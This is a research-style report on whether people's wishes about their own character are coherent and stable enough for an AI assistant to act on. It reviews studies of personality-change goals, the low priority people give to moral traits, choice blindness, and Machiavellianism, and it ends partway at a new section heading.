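# Are people's preferences about their own character coherent and stable enough for an AI system to act on?

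## What is a preference about one's own character?

People have preferences about themselves as well as about the world. Many want to be more patient, more organised or more honest than they are, and some want to be tougher or shrewder. Psychologists study these wishes with questionnaires, economists look for evidence of related wishes in what people do with their money, and philosophers disagree about how much authority such wishes have over a person's other wants. An AI assistant that keeps notes on its users, or adapts to them, may now act on what they say about who they hope to become.

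A hypothetical user, Maya, tells her assistant on Monday that she wants to become a kinder person. On Thursday she asks it for tactics to outmanoeuvre a colleague who is after the same promotion. The two requests may contradict each other, if she wants to treat everyone at work gently and also to get the better of one of them by stealth. She may instead have changed her mind. Perhaps she felt bad on Monday after quarrelling with a friend, and the feeling had gone by Thursday. Or the wishes may be compatible. Maya could want to be warmer to most people and still hold her own against a rival who takes credit for her work, and by "outmanoeuvre" she may only mean reaching the manager first with good evidence.

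The best reply depends on which reading is right. If Maya's wishes contradict each other, the AI system has reason to ask her which matters more. If she changed her mind, it has reason to go by the later message. If the wishes are compatible, it should help with both. The two messages are not enough to tell which reading is right.

### First-order and second-order preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective ranking of one thing above another. "I want to be kinder" gives only one side of that comparison. Maya may well prefer being kinder to staying as she is, other things equal, but have no view on whether she would rather be kinder or get the promotion. If she thought about it, she might find only one ranking she could accept, or several, or none because she cannot compare kindness with success. An assistant that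 presses her to choose may therefore reveal a ranking she already had or prompt her to invent one.

A first-order preference ranks actions or outcomes, such as keeping the money rather than sharing it. A second-order preference is about which first-order preferences to have, such as wanting to be someone who prefers to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking and a malevolent person who would prefer not to prefer evil actions. Maya on Thursday may be a mild case of the second example, since she wants to beat her colleague by tactics but would like to be someone who did not find that appealing.

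Maya's two preferences are not strictly inconsistent. One ranks outcomes at the office and the other ranks possible versions of Maya, so she can hold both without ranking any pair of things in two opposite ways. But they favour different actions when she has to decide what to do. Some philosophers, drawing on Harry Frankfurt's account of such higher-level wants, take this mismatch as grounds for criticising the first-order preference. Followers of Hume reply that a basic preference is open to rational criticism only if it is inconsistent with others.

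Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, place the same distinction within four layers of preference that operate at once: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments about who one is, and abstract values. In this scheme, Maya's request for tactics is a practical goal, while her wish to be kinder belongs with her commitments about who she is. They point out a problem for anyone building an assistant, since the existence of layers does not show which layer should count as what the person wants.

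### The traits involved

Most personality research describes people on five dimensions, the Big Five: extraversion, conscientiousness, openness, emotional stability and agreeableness. Agreeableness covers kindness, cooperation and consideration, so Maya's wish on Monday falls mostly there. Another model, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. The dark triad is a cluster of three socially aversive traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which combines strategic manipulation, cynicism and self-interest.

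"Prosocial" here means disposed to give up something of one's own to benefit others. "Cunning" means skill and readiness in outmanoeuvring others for one's own ends. The nearest measured trait is Machiavellianism, but the match is loose. Machiavellianism questionnaires ask about attitudes, such as whether it is wise to tell people one's secrets, and a person can hold all of those attitudes and still be bad at outmanoeuvring others. Wanting the skill part of cunning is like wanting to play chess better, whereas wanting the readiness is a second-order preference because it means wanting to have different motives.

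Wanting more of a Big Five trait may mean wanting different motives, not only different habits. Psychologists have often distinguished "personality" (how a person typically behaves) from "character" (what the person values). The philosopher T. Ryan Byerly, in *Is improving your personality a moral duty or a category confusion?*, argues that the line is blurred. He cites an experiment in which participants adopted goals linked to extraversion or conscientiousness and then behaved in ways that matched those goals in their ordinary lives. If traits consist partly of goals, then wanting to be more agreeable is partly wanting to want different things. The experiment did not cover agreeableness, so this is an extrapolation, but it is plausible because it is hard to imagine someone becoming kinder without caring more about how others fare.

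### What people say and what they choose

A stated preference is what a person says they want. Psychologists call a stated wish to have more or less of a trait a change goal, and usually measure it on a rating scale. The trial protocol *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* describes how a study of a chatbot coach records these goals. Participants fill in a Big Five questionnaire and see their scores. They then pick one of nine profiles, such as "increase in agreeableness" or "decrease in extraversion", and rate the strength of the goal from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("totally"). The researchers left out a tenth profile, an increase in negative emotionality, for ethical reasons.

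Maya could enter her Monday wish on this form, but it has no option for her Thursday wish, since a decrease in agreeableness would make her blunter or colder, not more cunning. Each participant also chooses only one profile, so the form cannot record that someone wants two things that may conflict. This is not a problem in a coaching trial, which needs one target per person, but an assistant that stored its users' goals in the same format would miss the possible conflict between Maya's wishes.

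A change goal is also distinct from the trait itself. People tend to want to change the traits they relatively lack, but *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* summarises earlier studies that found only a weak link of this kind for agreeableness and none for honesty-humility. Machiavellianism correlated positively with wanting more of it. A system with Maya's trait scores would still have to find out what she wants them to be.

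A revealed preference is the ranking that would explain what a person chooses from the options available. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and no longer describing it in mental terms. Few economists went that far, but they kept the method of inferring preferences from choices, along with formal tests of whether a person's choices fit any single ranking. The available options matter a good deal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite guest offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing takes nothing, but when offered an apple, an orange or nothing, she takes the apple. Someone who saw only the refusal would wrongly conclude that she does not like apples.

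Choices also depend on beliefs. If Maya stays late to help her rival with a report, she may be acting out of kindness, or she may expect to call in the favour later. Preferences about character raise a further difficulty, because nobody can pick a character from a set of options. An observer sees only indirect evidence, such as Maya signing up for a course in listening or asking a friend to tell her when she has been sharp. The obvious recourse is to ask people what they prefer, and to treat their answers either as more behaviour or as reports from the only person who can observe the preference from the inside. Even a researcher who trusts choices more would therefore find it hard to do without stated preferences here.

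### Coherence and stability

A person's preferences are coherent if they agree with one another at one time, across different descriptions, questions and methods. A preference is stable if it stays the same over time, apart from measurement error. For example, a person who rates a goal at 5 in March and at 6 in April may still have the same preference.

Coherence and stability can each fail while the other holds. Suppose that Maya, asked every month for two years, always gives equally high ratings to "I want to put other people first" and "I want to put my own interests first". Her answers are stable but inconsistent with each other. A standard example in philosophy has the same structure. A collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers. A dealer can keep taking her money by offering the same three trades in turn, but only as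 long as her preferences don't change.

Now suppose that at twenty-five Maya wants to be ruthless. She says so however the question is phrased, and she turns down a friendly workplace for a cut-throat one. At thirty-five she wants to be gentle, says so just as consistently, and gives up pay to work among people she can help. Her preferences are coherent at each age but not stable over the decade. An assistant that still relied on what she told it at twenty-five would be acting on preferences she no longer holds.

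### Five tests of a wish

A wish could be coherent and stable and still be one that Maya would reject after a moment's thought, or one that her assistant had talked her into. Five tests together cover what matters: the wish stays the same when the question is reworded, it agrees with choices that required the person to give something up, it lasts, the person endorses it on reflection, and the system did not produce it.

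Decision researchers have repeatedly found that people's answers depend on how a question is asked. Kanwal and Tran describe the classic case in which people favour a medical treatment more when they read about survival rates than when they read about the equivalent death rates. They also note that stated preferences differ according to whether people choose, rate or price the options. None of this evidence concerns character, but the effect is probably stronger for trait words, since most of them carry praise or blame. If Maya wants to be "strategic" and recoils from "manipulative", she may be reacting to the tone of the words. She may also take them to mean two different traits, in which case her answers don't conflict. A fair test changes the wording but still describes the same trait.

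One test of whether people want to change their character is what they give up to do it. If Maya says she wants to be kinder but never gives up anything for it, such as an evening a week or sole credit for a project, her wish looks doubtful. The test needs care when the wish is second-order, meaning that it is about one's own desires. A smoker who would prefer not to want cigarettes still smokes, but this doesn't show that the wish is fake, because the desire to smoke is what the smoker wishes to lose. Better evidence would be the time, money or effort the smoker puts into trying to stop and, for Maya, what she gives up in order to change.

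To test a preference's **duration**, one asks the person again after weeks or months and compares the answers. The reason for a change matters as much as the change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons: people adapt to what is available to them, drift, learn new facts, reflect, or deliberately take up a new way of life. Maya's wish was flimsy if she drops it because her mood has lifted, but not if she drops it because she has become kinder or has learned that her friends never thought her unkind.

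**Reflection.** A demanding version of this test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Richard Arneson, depends on what Maya would prefer after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. That is hard to find out. A modest version is to describe the trade-offs to her and listen to her response. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds such a dialogue into an AI system, partly because consumer research found that people who had to think about trade-offs stated their preferences more consistently. This consistency may come from better self-understanding or from people sticking to what they have just said aloud.

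**Origin.** If Maya's assistant had told her several times that she sounded harsh, and had praised her whenever she softened a message, it would have partly caused her announcement on Monday. For cases like this, Kanwal and Tran propose comparing the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system's actual conduct with those the person would have under some baseline conduct. They limit the gap between the two, both at each step and added up over time. Nobody can observe what Maya would have wanted had she never used the assistant, so in practice one would have to compare groups of users. Choosing the baseline also requires judgement. It might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap cannot be zero, because asking people what they want helps to form their answer.

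### How much is enough

How firm a wish must be before an assistant acts on it depends on what the assistant would do. It could answer a single request, remember a goal, or steer its advice over months, and it would need stronger evidence for the last than for the first.

When Maya asks for help with one email, her deeper wishes matter little, since she can read the draft and then send or delete it. The assistant needs to know what she means and, in the case of the colleague, whether her request would wrong him, which doesn't depend on how well her preferences fit together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about preference learning, which fits a model of what people want to their choices, ratings or comparisons and then optimises a system against it. The model is usually a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes that the system tries to raise. They think this is acceptable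 in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how they would trade cost against quality, but not for an assistant that accompanies someone through life.

An assistant needs stronger evidence of a goal before storing it. Once it has stored "wants to be kinder", the note can affect its replies to requests that Maya never connected with her character, including Thursday's, so a passing mood can have lasting effects. Before the assistant stores the goal, it should at least be clear that Maya expresses the same wish when the question is worded differently, and that she still has it some weeks later.

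Steering is the hardest case. An assistant that spends months nudging Maya towards kindness, through what it suggests and what it leaves out, helps shape her character, and all five tests apply. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements on a system should grow with its influence. Simple models of preference may be enough when the influence is slight and brief, while systems that persist and personalise need stronger guarantees. This is a design argument that they have not tested by experiment, but Maya's case gives it some support. After three months of steering, her statement that she values kindness is partly a result of the steering. To learn whether she wanted this, the assistant would need evidence from before the steering began, or from parts of her life that its advice did not affect.

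## Do people say they want to be kinder and more honest?

Most people say they want to be kinder when a questionnaire asks them directly. Far fewer mention kindness when they describe in their own words what they would change about themselves, or choose it when they can pick only a few changes. People also tend to want to be kinder or more honest less strongly than they want to be calmer or more disciplined. The size of that difference and the share of people who want to change at all depend on how researchers ask the question.

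### How researchers ask

Researchers usually study this with a rating scale. For *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, the psychologists Fabian Gander and Lisa Wagner gave participants short descriptions of 24 "character strengths", a standard list of valued traits that includes kindness, honesty and fairness. Participants rated each one from −2 ("much less than I currently am") to 2 ("much more than I currently am"), with 0 for no change. Traits are easy to compare because everyone rates the same list. But participants can say they want more of every trait, since the scale doesn't make them give up one to get another.

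Open questions avoid this problem. In *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?*, Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues (2021) asked 13,278 college students in 55 countries and Hong Kong if they were currently trying to change their personality. About 60% said yes, and they could then describe the change in their own words. Among those who did, 30% wanted more emotional stability, 20% more conscientiousness, 16% more extraversion and 14% more agreeableness. If they are typical of all the students trying to change, only about 8% of the whole sample were working on agreeableness. Baranski and colleagues chose open answers partly because rating scales may lead people to endorse attractive traits they aren't trying to acquire. Open questions probably undercount people who want to change, since a student who would gladly be kinder may not think of it when asked.

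Researchers can also ask people who know the person. For a master's thesis at Michigan State University, *Exploring Characteristics and Predictors Associated with Lack of Desire for Volitional Personality Change*, Ackerman (2025) collected 610 such reports on 383 students. The informants' views of whether a student wanted to change correlated only weakly with the student's own answers (about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The correlations were higher for the Big Five traits themselves, from 0.32 to 0.53. Friends and relatives seem to know a person's traits better than they know whether the person wants to change them.

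About 80% of the informants disagreed that the student should change their personality in general. But the students had picked the informants and probably chose people who liked them. Honesty is also especially hard for others to judge. In Gander and Wagner's German-speaking sample, participants and their informants agreed less about the participants' honesty than about any other strength (0.17, compared with 0.61 for spirituality). Informants are therefore a poor check on people who say they are already honest enough.

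### Where moral traits rank

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own moral and other traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well to rate the same traits and say how much they wanted the participants to change. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness.

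The difference was starker when participants had to set priorities. *When deciding how to improve our personalities, moral character is not a priority* (Reynolds, 2020) gives the figures for one of the study's two groups. In that group, 48% of participants put becoming less anxious among their top three desired changes, and 44% put becoming less depressed. Only 9% put becoming more compassionate in their top three, and 3% becoming more moral in general. The last figure may be low partly because people who say they want to be more moral are admitting that they are less good than they should be, which is harder to admit than being disorganised.

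The informants wanted much the same changes as the participants, only less strongly. According to Reynolds, they seemed to favour changes that would make the person's life better or happier. This makes it harder to explain the low ranking of moral traits by simple selfishness, since friends benefit from a person's honesty and compassion and might be expected to care about them more than the person does.

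Gander and Wagner found a similar order in two larger samples: 2,792 German-speaking adults who had signed up for an online well-being programme, and 6,787 English-speaking visitors to a website that offers free character surveys. On average, both groups wanted to increase all 24 strengths, but they wanted smaller increases in kindness, honesty, fairness, forgiveness and humility than in the average strength, and larger ones in self-regulation, perseverance, bravery and hope. Love and gratitude were also among the strengths people most wanted to increase, so the pattern is not a general lack of interest in other people.

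In the German-speaking sample, 1,018 participants chose one strength to work on for eight weeks. Self-regulation was the most popular, with 16%, while 3% chose honesty, 1% kindness and fewer than 1% fairness. An even spread would have given each strength about 4%. Participants could choose only from the five strengths they had rated highest for increase, so their choices add limited evidence beyond the ratings.

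These results suggest that the wish to be kinder is common but weak. A participant who rates kindness at 1 and self-regulation at 2 wants both, but will work on self-regulation if there is time for only one. If an assistant asked its users whether they would like to be kinder, a great many would say yes, but the assistant would learn little about what they would give up to become kinder.

People have definite ideas about moral improvement when asked. In *How and why people want to be more moral* (2023), Jessie Sun and four colleagues asked 1,818 participants across two studies to describe one change that would make them more moral. Greater compassion was the most common answer, and participants more often described doing more good than doing less harm. Because the question was only about moral changes, the answers show which one people would choose but not how much they want it compared with,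 say, becoming less anxious. According to PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral*, the researchers acknowledged as a further limitation that participants described changes they were motivated to make, not ones they were already trying to make.

### Why the wish is weaker

People wish for moral change less than for other kinds of change partly because they think they are already good. Someone who rates their own kindness at 5 out of 5 has no room to want more. But Sun and Goodwin found that wishes for moral change were weaker even after they controlled for people's current trait levels. Among people who rated themselves equally well on honesty and sociability, the wish to be more honest would still tend to be weaker than the wish to be more sociable.

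Jessie Sun and Jonathan Berman (2025) tested several explanations against each other in *What's In It for Me?*. A London Business School article with the same title, based on an interview with Berman, lists the explanations. People might want to repair their weaknesses, and see few moral ones. They might avoid changing traits that are central to who they are, or favour traits that would help them improve in other ways. They might expect moral change to benefit them less, or believe that moral traits are harder to change. An earlier version of the paper, *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement*, reported three studies with 252, 303 and 301 participants, and the published version adds a supplemental study of 110. All the participants were based in the UK.

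Two of these explanations held up. Participants already saw themselves as close to ideally moral, and they expected other improvements to do more for their goals and, to a lesser extent, for their everyday happiness. They did not generally think becoming more moral would make them worse off. The description of morality in the first study mentioned self-sacrifice, which could have suggested a drawback, so the researchers removed that mention from the next study. For these participants, the main drawback of moral improvement was missing the benefits of working on something else.

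The study of 1,818 people supports the same conclusion. The best predictor of how motivated a person was to make a moral change was how much they believed it would improve their own well-being. In *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, published by her university, Washington University in St. Louis, Sun said that nearly half of respondents were most motivated to become more moral for their own sake, and 16% for the sake of their immediate family. These are correlations and self-reports, so it could be that wanting to be kinder leads people to exaggerate the benefits. But if people want to be kinder because they expect it to make them happier, their wish is conditional, and they have a reason to drop it if kindness turns out to be draining.

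Respondents expected becoming more honest to bring fewer benefits than becoming kinder, both for themselves and for other people. Sun suggests that some of them tell white lies because they think the truth would hurt people's feelings. For them, wanting to be kind is a reason not to become more honest. A system that recorded both wishes as "wants to be more moral" would not capture this conflict.

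Gander and Wagner also tried to separate morality from well-being, but they compared traits instead of asking people for their reasons. They scored each strength's moral value by how closely it correlated with people's ratings of their own moral character, and its value for well-being by how closely it correlated with a questionnaire on how well life was going. By itself, higher moral value predicted weaker wishes for change in both samples. This effect disappeared when they analyzed all the attributes together, and only the link with well-being still reliably predicted wishes for change in both samples. The best predictor was how good for well-being participants themselves believed a strength to be, though this was measured only in the English-speaking sample.

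How moral a trait is may still affect its ranking. The comparison covers only 24 strengths, and the more moral ones also tended to have weaker links with well-being, so the two influences are hard to separate. The analysis does show that the low ranking of kindness and honesty can be explained without assuming that people dislike being moral.

People generally want more of the traits they lack, but people who are low in kindness or honesty are an exception. In *Who wants to change and how?*, Thielmann and de Vries (2021) found this exception for agreeableness when they pooled earlier studies of the Big Five, and for honesty-humility in three studies of their own that used the HEXACO model. HEXACO agreeableness did follow the general tendency, but in that model the trait is mostly about patience and forgiveness.

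Ackerman's informants were more likely to say that a student should change when the student scored low on agreeableness. But students whom informants rated as disagreeable were no more likely than others to say they wanted to change. Disagreeable people may not feel a problem that those around them notice.

Thielmann and de Vries then told people their scores before asking what they wanted to change. With this feedback, the differences between traits disappeared, and low scorers on honesty-humility wanted more of it just as low scorers on other traits did. The researchers take this to mean that people generally want to improve once they know themselves well enough. That is plausible for honesty, because few people think of themselves as dishonest. Another possible explanation is that some participants took a low score from a psychologist as a sign of what they ought to want.

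In the coaching trial described earlier, participants see their scores before they pick a goal. These results suggest that this order could increase the number who choose agreeableness. The later answer is the better one for an assistant to act on if the feedback corrects a mistaken self-image, but the earlier answer is better if the feedback pressures people. Researchers could try to tell which is happening by asking again some weeks later, after people have stopped thinking about their scores.

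For most of the HEXACO traits, people wanted to change because they saw their current level as socially undesirable. This did not explain their wishes about honesty-humility or openness. Thielmann and de Vries connect those wishes with differences in people's values. For example, someone who values getting ahead may know that modesty is admired and still not want to be more modest.

### How much the wording matters

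Published estimates of how many people want to change their personality range from about a third to nearly everyone. Ackerman compares three of them. Hudson and Roberts found in 2014 that 87 to 97% of respondents wanted to change, depending on the trait. Robinson and colleagues found in 2015 that 56 to 72% of college students had a goal to increase extraversion, conscientiousness or openness, or to reduce neuroticism. In Ackerman's own pilot study, 32% of participants said they would change their personality.

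The first range includes agreeableness. Baranski and colleagues report the 87% figure for agreeableness, while Ackerman's summary lists it for extraversion and gives a slightly higher figure for agreeableness. In both accounts, almost nine in ten people said they wanted to be more agreeable. This is far higher than the figure of about 8% in the international survey, but the two figures come from different people who answered different questions.

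Answers depend heavily on who is asked. Hudson and Roberts surveyed Americans, while Robinson and colleagues surveyed people in Iran, China and the UK. Baranski and colleagues asked students in many countries the same question, and the share trying to change ranged from 21% in Kenya to 82% in Thailand. Translation into 42 languages may account for some of that spread. Even so, no one can safely attribute a gap between two studies to wording when their samples came from different countries.

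Ackerman removed this difficulty by asking the same 1,102 students about both desires and goals. The students were mostly women, with an average age of 19. The questionnaire first defined a desire as simply wanting to change and a goal as intending to try. (Elsewhere in this report, "change goal" covers both.) Students answered each question about their personality in general and then about each Big Five trait.

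| Subject of the question | Want to change | Have a goal to change |
|---|---|---|
| Personality in general | 37% | 29% |
| Agreeableness | 39% | 29% |
| Openness | 47% | 34% |
| Conscientiousness | 49% | 38% |
| Emotional stability | 55% | 45% |
| Extraversion | 57% | 44% |
| At least one of the five traits | 90% | 76% |

Asking about goals instead of desires lowered the figures by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap between the 2014 and 2015 studies was 25 points or more, so the difference in wording probably explains only part of it. Nearly a quarter of the students who wanted to change in agreeableness said they had no goal to do so, perhaps because they thought it too much effort. About 8% of those who did not want to change in agreeableness said they had a goal to do so. Ackerman suggests that such people may feel they have to change for the sake of the results, much as someone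 might plan to go to the dentist without wanting to.

The level of detail in the question mattered more. Only 37% of students agreed that they wanted to change their personality, yet 90% wanted to change at least one of the five traits. This is partly because five questions give a person five chances to say yes. But 46% of students said they did not want to change their personality, and only about 10% wanted to change none of the traits. At least 36% must therefore have said they did not want to change their personality and also that they wanted to change at least one trait.

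These students may have given seemingly contradictory answers because they understood the questions differently. "Changing my personality" can sound like becoming a different person, while a change in extraversion might mean talking more at parties. Ackerman offers two other explanations. People may not think of anything to change until a list reminds them, or they may feel awkward answering "no" five times to a researcher who is clearly interested in change. She has planned an experiment to test whether the detail of the questions or their number is responsible. The higher figures are closer to the truth if lists remind people of wishes they already have, and the lower figures are closer if lists put pressure on people.

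The reasons people gave also depended on how the question was asked. In the pilot study, participants explained in their own words why they would not change, and fewer than 1% said that change was too difficult. In the main study, about 12% chose that reason from a list. Low self-esteem and unhappiness were among the most common reasons for wanting to change when people chose from a list, but among the rarest when they answered in their own words.

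The 39% of students who wanted to change in agreeableness may not all have wanted to be kinder. Ackerman asked whether they wanted to "change in" a trait, but not in which direction, so some may have wanted to be less agreeable, perhaps because they found it hard to say no. Probably only a small number did, since few of Gander and Wagner's participants wanted less of any strength.

These percentages are a poor guide to how many people want to be kinder, but the ranking of traits is more dependable. Agreeableness came last of the five traits in Ackerman's sample, whether she asked about desires or goals, and behind three others in the open answers that Baranski and colleagues collected. Gander and Wagner's two samples answered nearly the same question in different languages and ranked the 24 strengths in a very similar order (a rank correlation of 0.86). A system could therefore put more trust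 in an answer to "Would you rather be kinder or more organised?" than in an answer to "Do you want to be kinder?"

### Traits that people regard as themselves

Some people may be reluctant to change how kind they are because they see kindness as part of their identity. Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin tested a version of this idea in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008). In four studies, they asked young, healthy people whether they would take a drug that improved a particular social, emotional or mental ability. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. They considered kindness and empathy fundamental too.

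Moral objections did not explain this reluctance. How morally acceptable people found an enhancement predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. When an advertisement said a drug would enable people to be who they really were, rather than improve on who they were, people became more interested in the fundamental enhancements and no longer preferred the less fundamental ones.

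A person can refuse a kindness pill and still want to be kinder. They may want to become kinder through their own efforts, or doubt that kindness from a pill would really be theirs. Students in Ackerman's study had similar concerns. Of those who did not want to change their personality, 82% ticked a reason about being unique and 72% ticked one about staying true to themselves. They chose these reasons from a list, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. The answers still suggest that a person's view of a change depends partly on whether they think it would make them less like themselves or express more fully who they already are. Maya might turn down an offer to "make you a kinder person" and accept one to "help you show people that you care", even if both led to the same coaching.

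### When people defend answers they never gave

Experiments on "choice blindness" raise a more basic doubt about stated preferences. Researchers secretly swap a person's answer for a different one and watch whether the person notices. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied this method to moral attitudes in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people a survey on a clipboard that asked how much they agreed with statements about moral principles or current issues. Two of the statements were on a slip of paper stuck to the page. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, glue pulled the slip away and exposed the same statements with the opposite meaning, next to the participants' original ratings.

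The researchers then asked participants to read out some of the statements and explain their ratings. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements. Many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

Later work extended the finding to politics. Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who accepted a false record of their political attitudes moved towards the false position, and that the shift was still detectable a week later. But a 2017 study in Argentina by Rieznik and colleagues found limits to the effect.

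In that study, how confident people were and how strongly they agreed predicted whether an answer was easy or very hard to manipulate. Participants were also less confident in the swapped answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the swap. The manipulation did not change how they intended to vote, although it had in an earlier Swedish experiment.

None of these experiments asked people what kind of person they wanted to be. If the effect also applies to preferences about character, many people who told a researcher they wanted to be gentler would then defend a wish to be tougher. That could mean they had no preference to begin with and made one up when someone asked them to explain it.

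That conclusion goes further than the evidence. People have good reason to trust a form they have just filled in by hand, so someone who accepts an altered answer may have a view but misremember what they wrote. In Argentina, the drop in confidence suggests that something of the original attitude survived the swap. Strongly held answers were also harder to reverse than weak ones, which would be surprising if people had no preferences at all. A single report is probably a noisy sign of a preference, and noisiest when the preference is weak. Wishes to be kinder are mostly weak, so they may be among the easier ones to reverse.

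Suppose an assistant with a memory wrongly records that Maya wants to be tougher, and later asks her, "You said you wanted to be tougher. Is that still right?" She may agree, explain why, and come to believe it. Her agreement would be poor evidence that the note was correct. The assistant would learn more by asking her what she wants to be like, without mentioning the note, and comparing her answer with it.

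## Do people want to be more cunning, and does that conflict with wanting to be kinder?

Some people say they want to be more manipulative, and many of them also say they want to be kinder. In the main study of these two wishes, exercises in kindness made students less manipulative, even those who had said they wanted to become more so. The apparent conflict may come partly from questionnaires that use one name for both careful planning and exploiting other people.

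### Who wants more of a dark trait

Nathan Hudson, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University (SMU), followed 467 students for about four months in a study that appeared online in March 2022. According to SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits*, the students, whose average age was 20, rated how much they wanted to change each of the Big Five traits and each trait of the dark triad. They then received tasks to help them make the changes they wanted, and in 16 weekly rounds they answered questions about how strongly they showed each trait. Hudson measured the dark traits with a survey based on the Short Dark Triad, a list of 27 statements. Students who agreed with many of the statements could therefore score high without having a clinical disorder.

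Published accounts differ on what the students wanted. *Pandora's Box* (2022), a psychiatry journal's round-up of new research, reports that participants in general did not want to change their dark traits. According to SMU, most of the high scorers did not want to change their narcissism or psychopathy, but "most wanted to increase Machiavellianism". The quoted "most" could refer to the high scorers or to the whole sample.

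The accounts fit together if SMU meant only the high scorers. Spalding (2022), in *"Dark Triad" Personality Traits Can Be Reduced*, reports that students higher in Machiavellianism were more likely to want even more of it. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* also reports this positive link, but finds none for narcissism or psychopathy. An average near zero can hide such a pattern. If half the students wanted one step more of a trait and half wanted one step less, the average would be zero although nobody wanted to stay the same. If SMU meant the whole sample, the accounts are harder to reconcile, unless "in general" refers to the three traits combined. The safest conclusion is that students who were already Machiavellian tended to want to become more so.

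That is unusual even among unattractive traits. In *Personality disorder traits*, Sleep, Lamkin and colleagues (2019) studied 197 pairs, each made up of a participant and someone who knew them. People who scored high on traits linked to personality disorders wanted higher levels of those traits than low scorers did, but lower levels than they already had. To use invented numbers, someone at 4 out of 5 might want to be at 2.5, and someone at 2 might want to be at 1.5. Highly Machiavellian students, by contrast, apparently wanted to become more Machiavellian, perhaps because, as Hudson suggests, they may see their willingness to use others as an asset.

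Some American adults outside the student population also want more dark traits. *New psychology research suggests people have more insight into their personality impairments* (Dolan, 2021) describes a survey of 497 adults in which the psychologists Chelsea Sleep, Donald Lynam and Joshua Miller asked about five groups of problem traits. About 23% of participants wanted more antagonism, which covers manipulativeness, deceitfulness and grandiosity, compared with 8% who wanted more negative emotion and 10% who wanted to be more detached from other people. Roughly half of the sample had screened positive for a personality disorder, so the share in the general population could well be different.

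### Wanting both

Hudson's students who wanted more of a dark trait also wanted to be more agreeable. This is close to what we would expect from arithmetic alone, though SMU presents it as a surprise. Hudson (2018) notes that the great majority of people say yes to each desirable trait on a rating scale. Suppose that 90% of a group want to be more agreeable and 23% want to be more antagonistic. Even if the 10% who don't want to be more agreeable all want to be more antagonistic, the other 13%, more than half of the antagonistic group, must want both.

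The overlap therefore shows that manipulative people, like everyone else, say they want to be kinder when a researcher asks, not that they especially want to be. But the wish to be kinder tends to be weak, as the review article *Do people want to change antagonistic personality traits* (2025) also concludes. A student could want to be a little kinder and a lot more cunning, and would still count as wanting both.

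### What the kindness exercises did

The tasks for agreeableness were small acts, such as students giving to charity money they would normally have spent on themselves, or asking a stranger about their life. Over the four months, these tasks reduced Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, but tasks aimed at the other Big Five traits did not reduce all three. According to SMU, the dark traits fell by more than the changes in agreeableness could explain. The dark traits also fell among students who had said they wanted to increase them.

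For a student who wanted to be both kinder and more Machiavellian, then, a programme that served the first wish defeated the second. Yet *Pandora's Box* also reports that how much students wanted to change their dark traits predicted how much those traits changed. Both results can be true, because a student who wanted to be more manipulative may have tended to become so while the exercises pushed in the opposite direction.

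Hudson suggests that people who would refuse treatment for being manipulative might agree to practise being agreeable, and become less manipulative anyway. Spalding remarks that this is rather Machiavellian for a psychological treatment.

This one study is weak evidence for a general claim. The students' tasks followed their own wishes, so those who practised kindness were probably keener to become kind than those who did not, which could explain some of the difference between them. The students also rated themselves, and someone who gave money to charity a few days ago may hesitate to agree that they like manipulating people, whether or not they would still do it. Spalding reports that the exercises made students more agreeable, but *Do people want to change antagonistic personality traits* concludes that programmes which succeed with other traits have struggled to raise agreeableness.

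Self-report may be less of a problem for the starting scores. In the study of pairs by Sleep and colleagues, participants rated themselves higher on the problem traits than people who knew them rated them, which we wouldn't expect if they were hiding their faults. But that study didn't follow people through a programme that in effect told them which way they were supposed to change.

### Do the wishes contradict each other?

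Wanting to be more cunning conflicts with wanting to be kinder if both wishes are about the same people on the same occasions. Maya cannot be considerate towards her colleague and exploit him in the same meeting. *Psychometric Properties of the Slovak Version of Short Dark Triad* (Čopková and Šafár, 2021) reviews studies, most of which found that more Machiavellian people were less agreeable. This suggests that cunning and kindness are hard to combine, but a negative correlation only shows that the combination is uncommon. A person can consistently want an uncommon combination, such as being both a champion sprinter and good at chess.

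Hudson guesses that highly Machiavellian people do want to be nice, but also feel that manipulation is a good way to get what they want. If he is right, they see kindness as part of the person they would like to be and cunning as a way to get other things. Someone can similarly want to be honest and also want to pay less tax than they owe, and may not notice the conflict until they fill in their tax return. Such wishes can coexist for years if nothing forces a choice.

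He adds that nobody wants to see themselves as bad, so people justify what they do. Some of them may mainly want to think of themselves as kind, which they could easily do without giving up any manipulation. A rating scale could not distinguish that wish from a wish to treat people better.

### Kind to friends, shrewd with rivals

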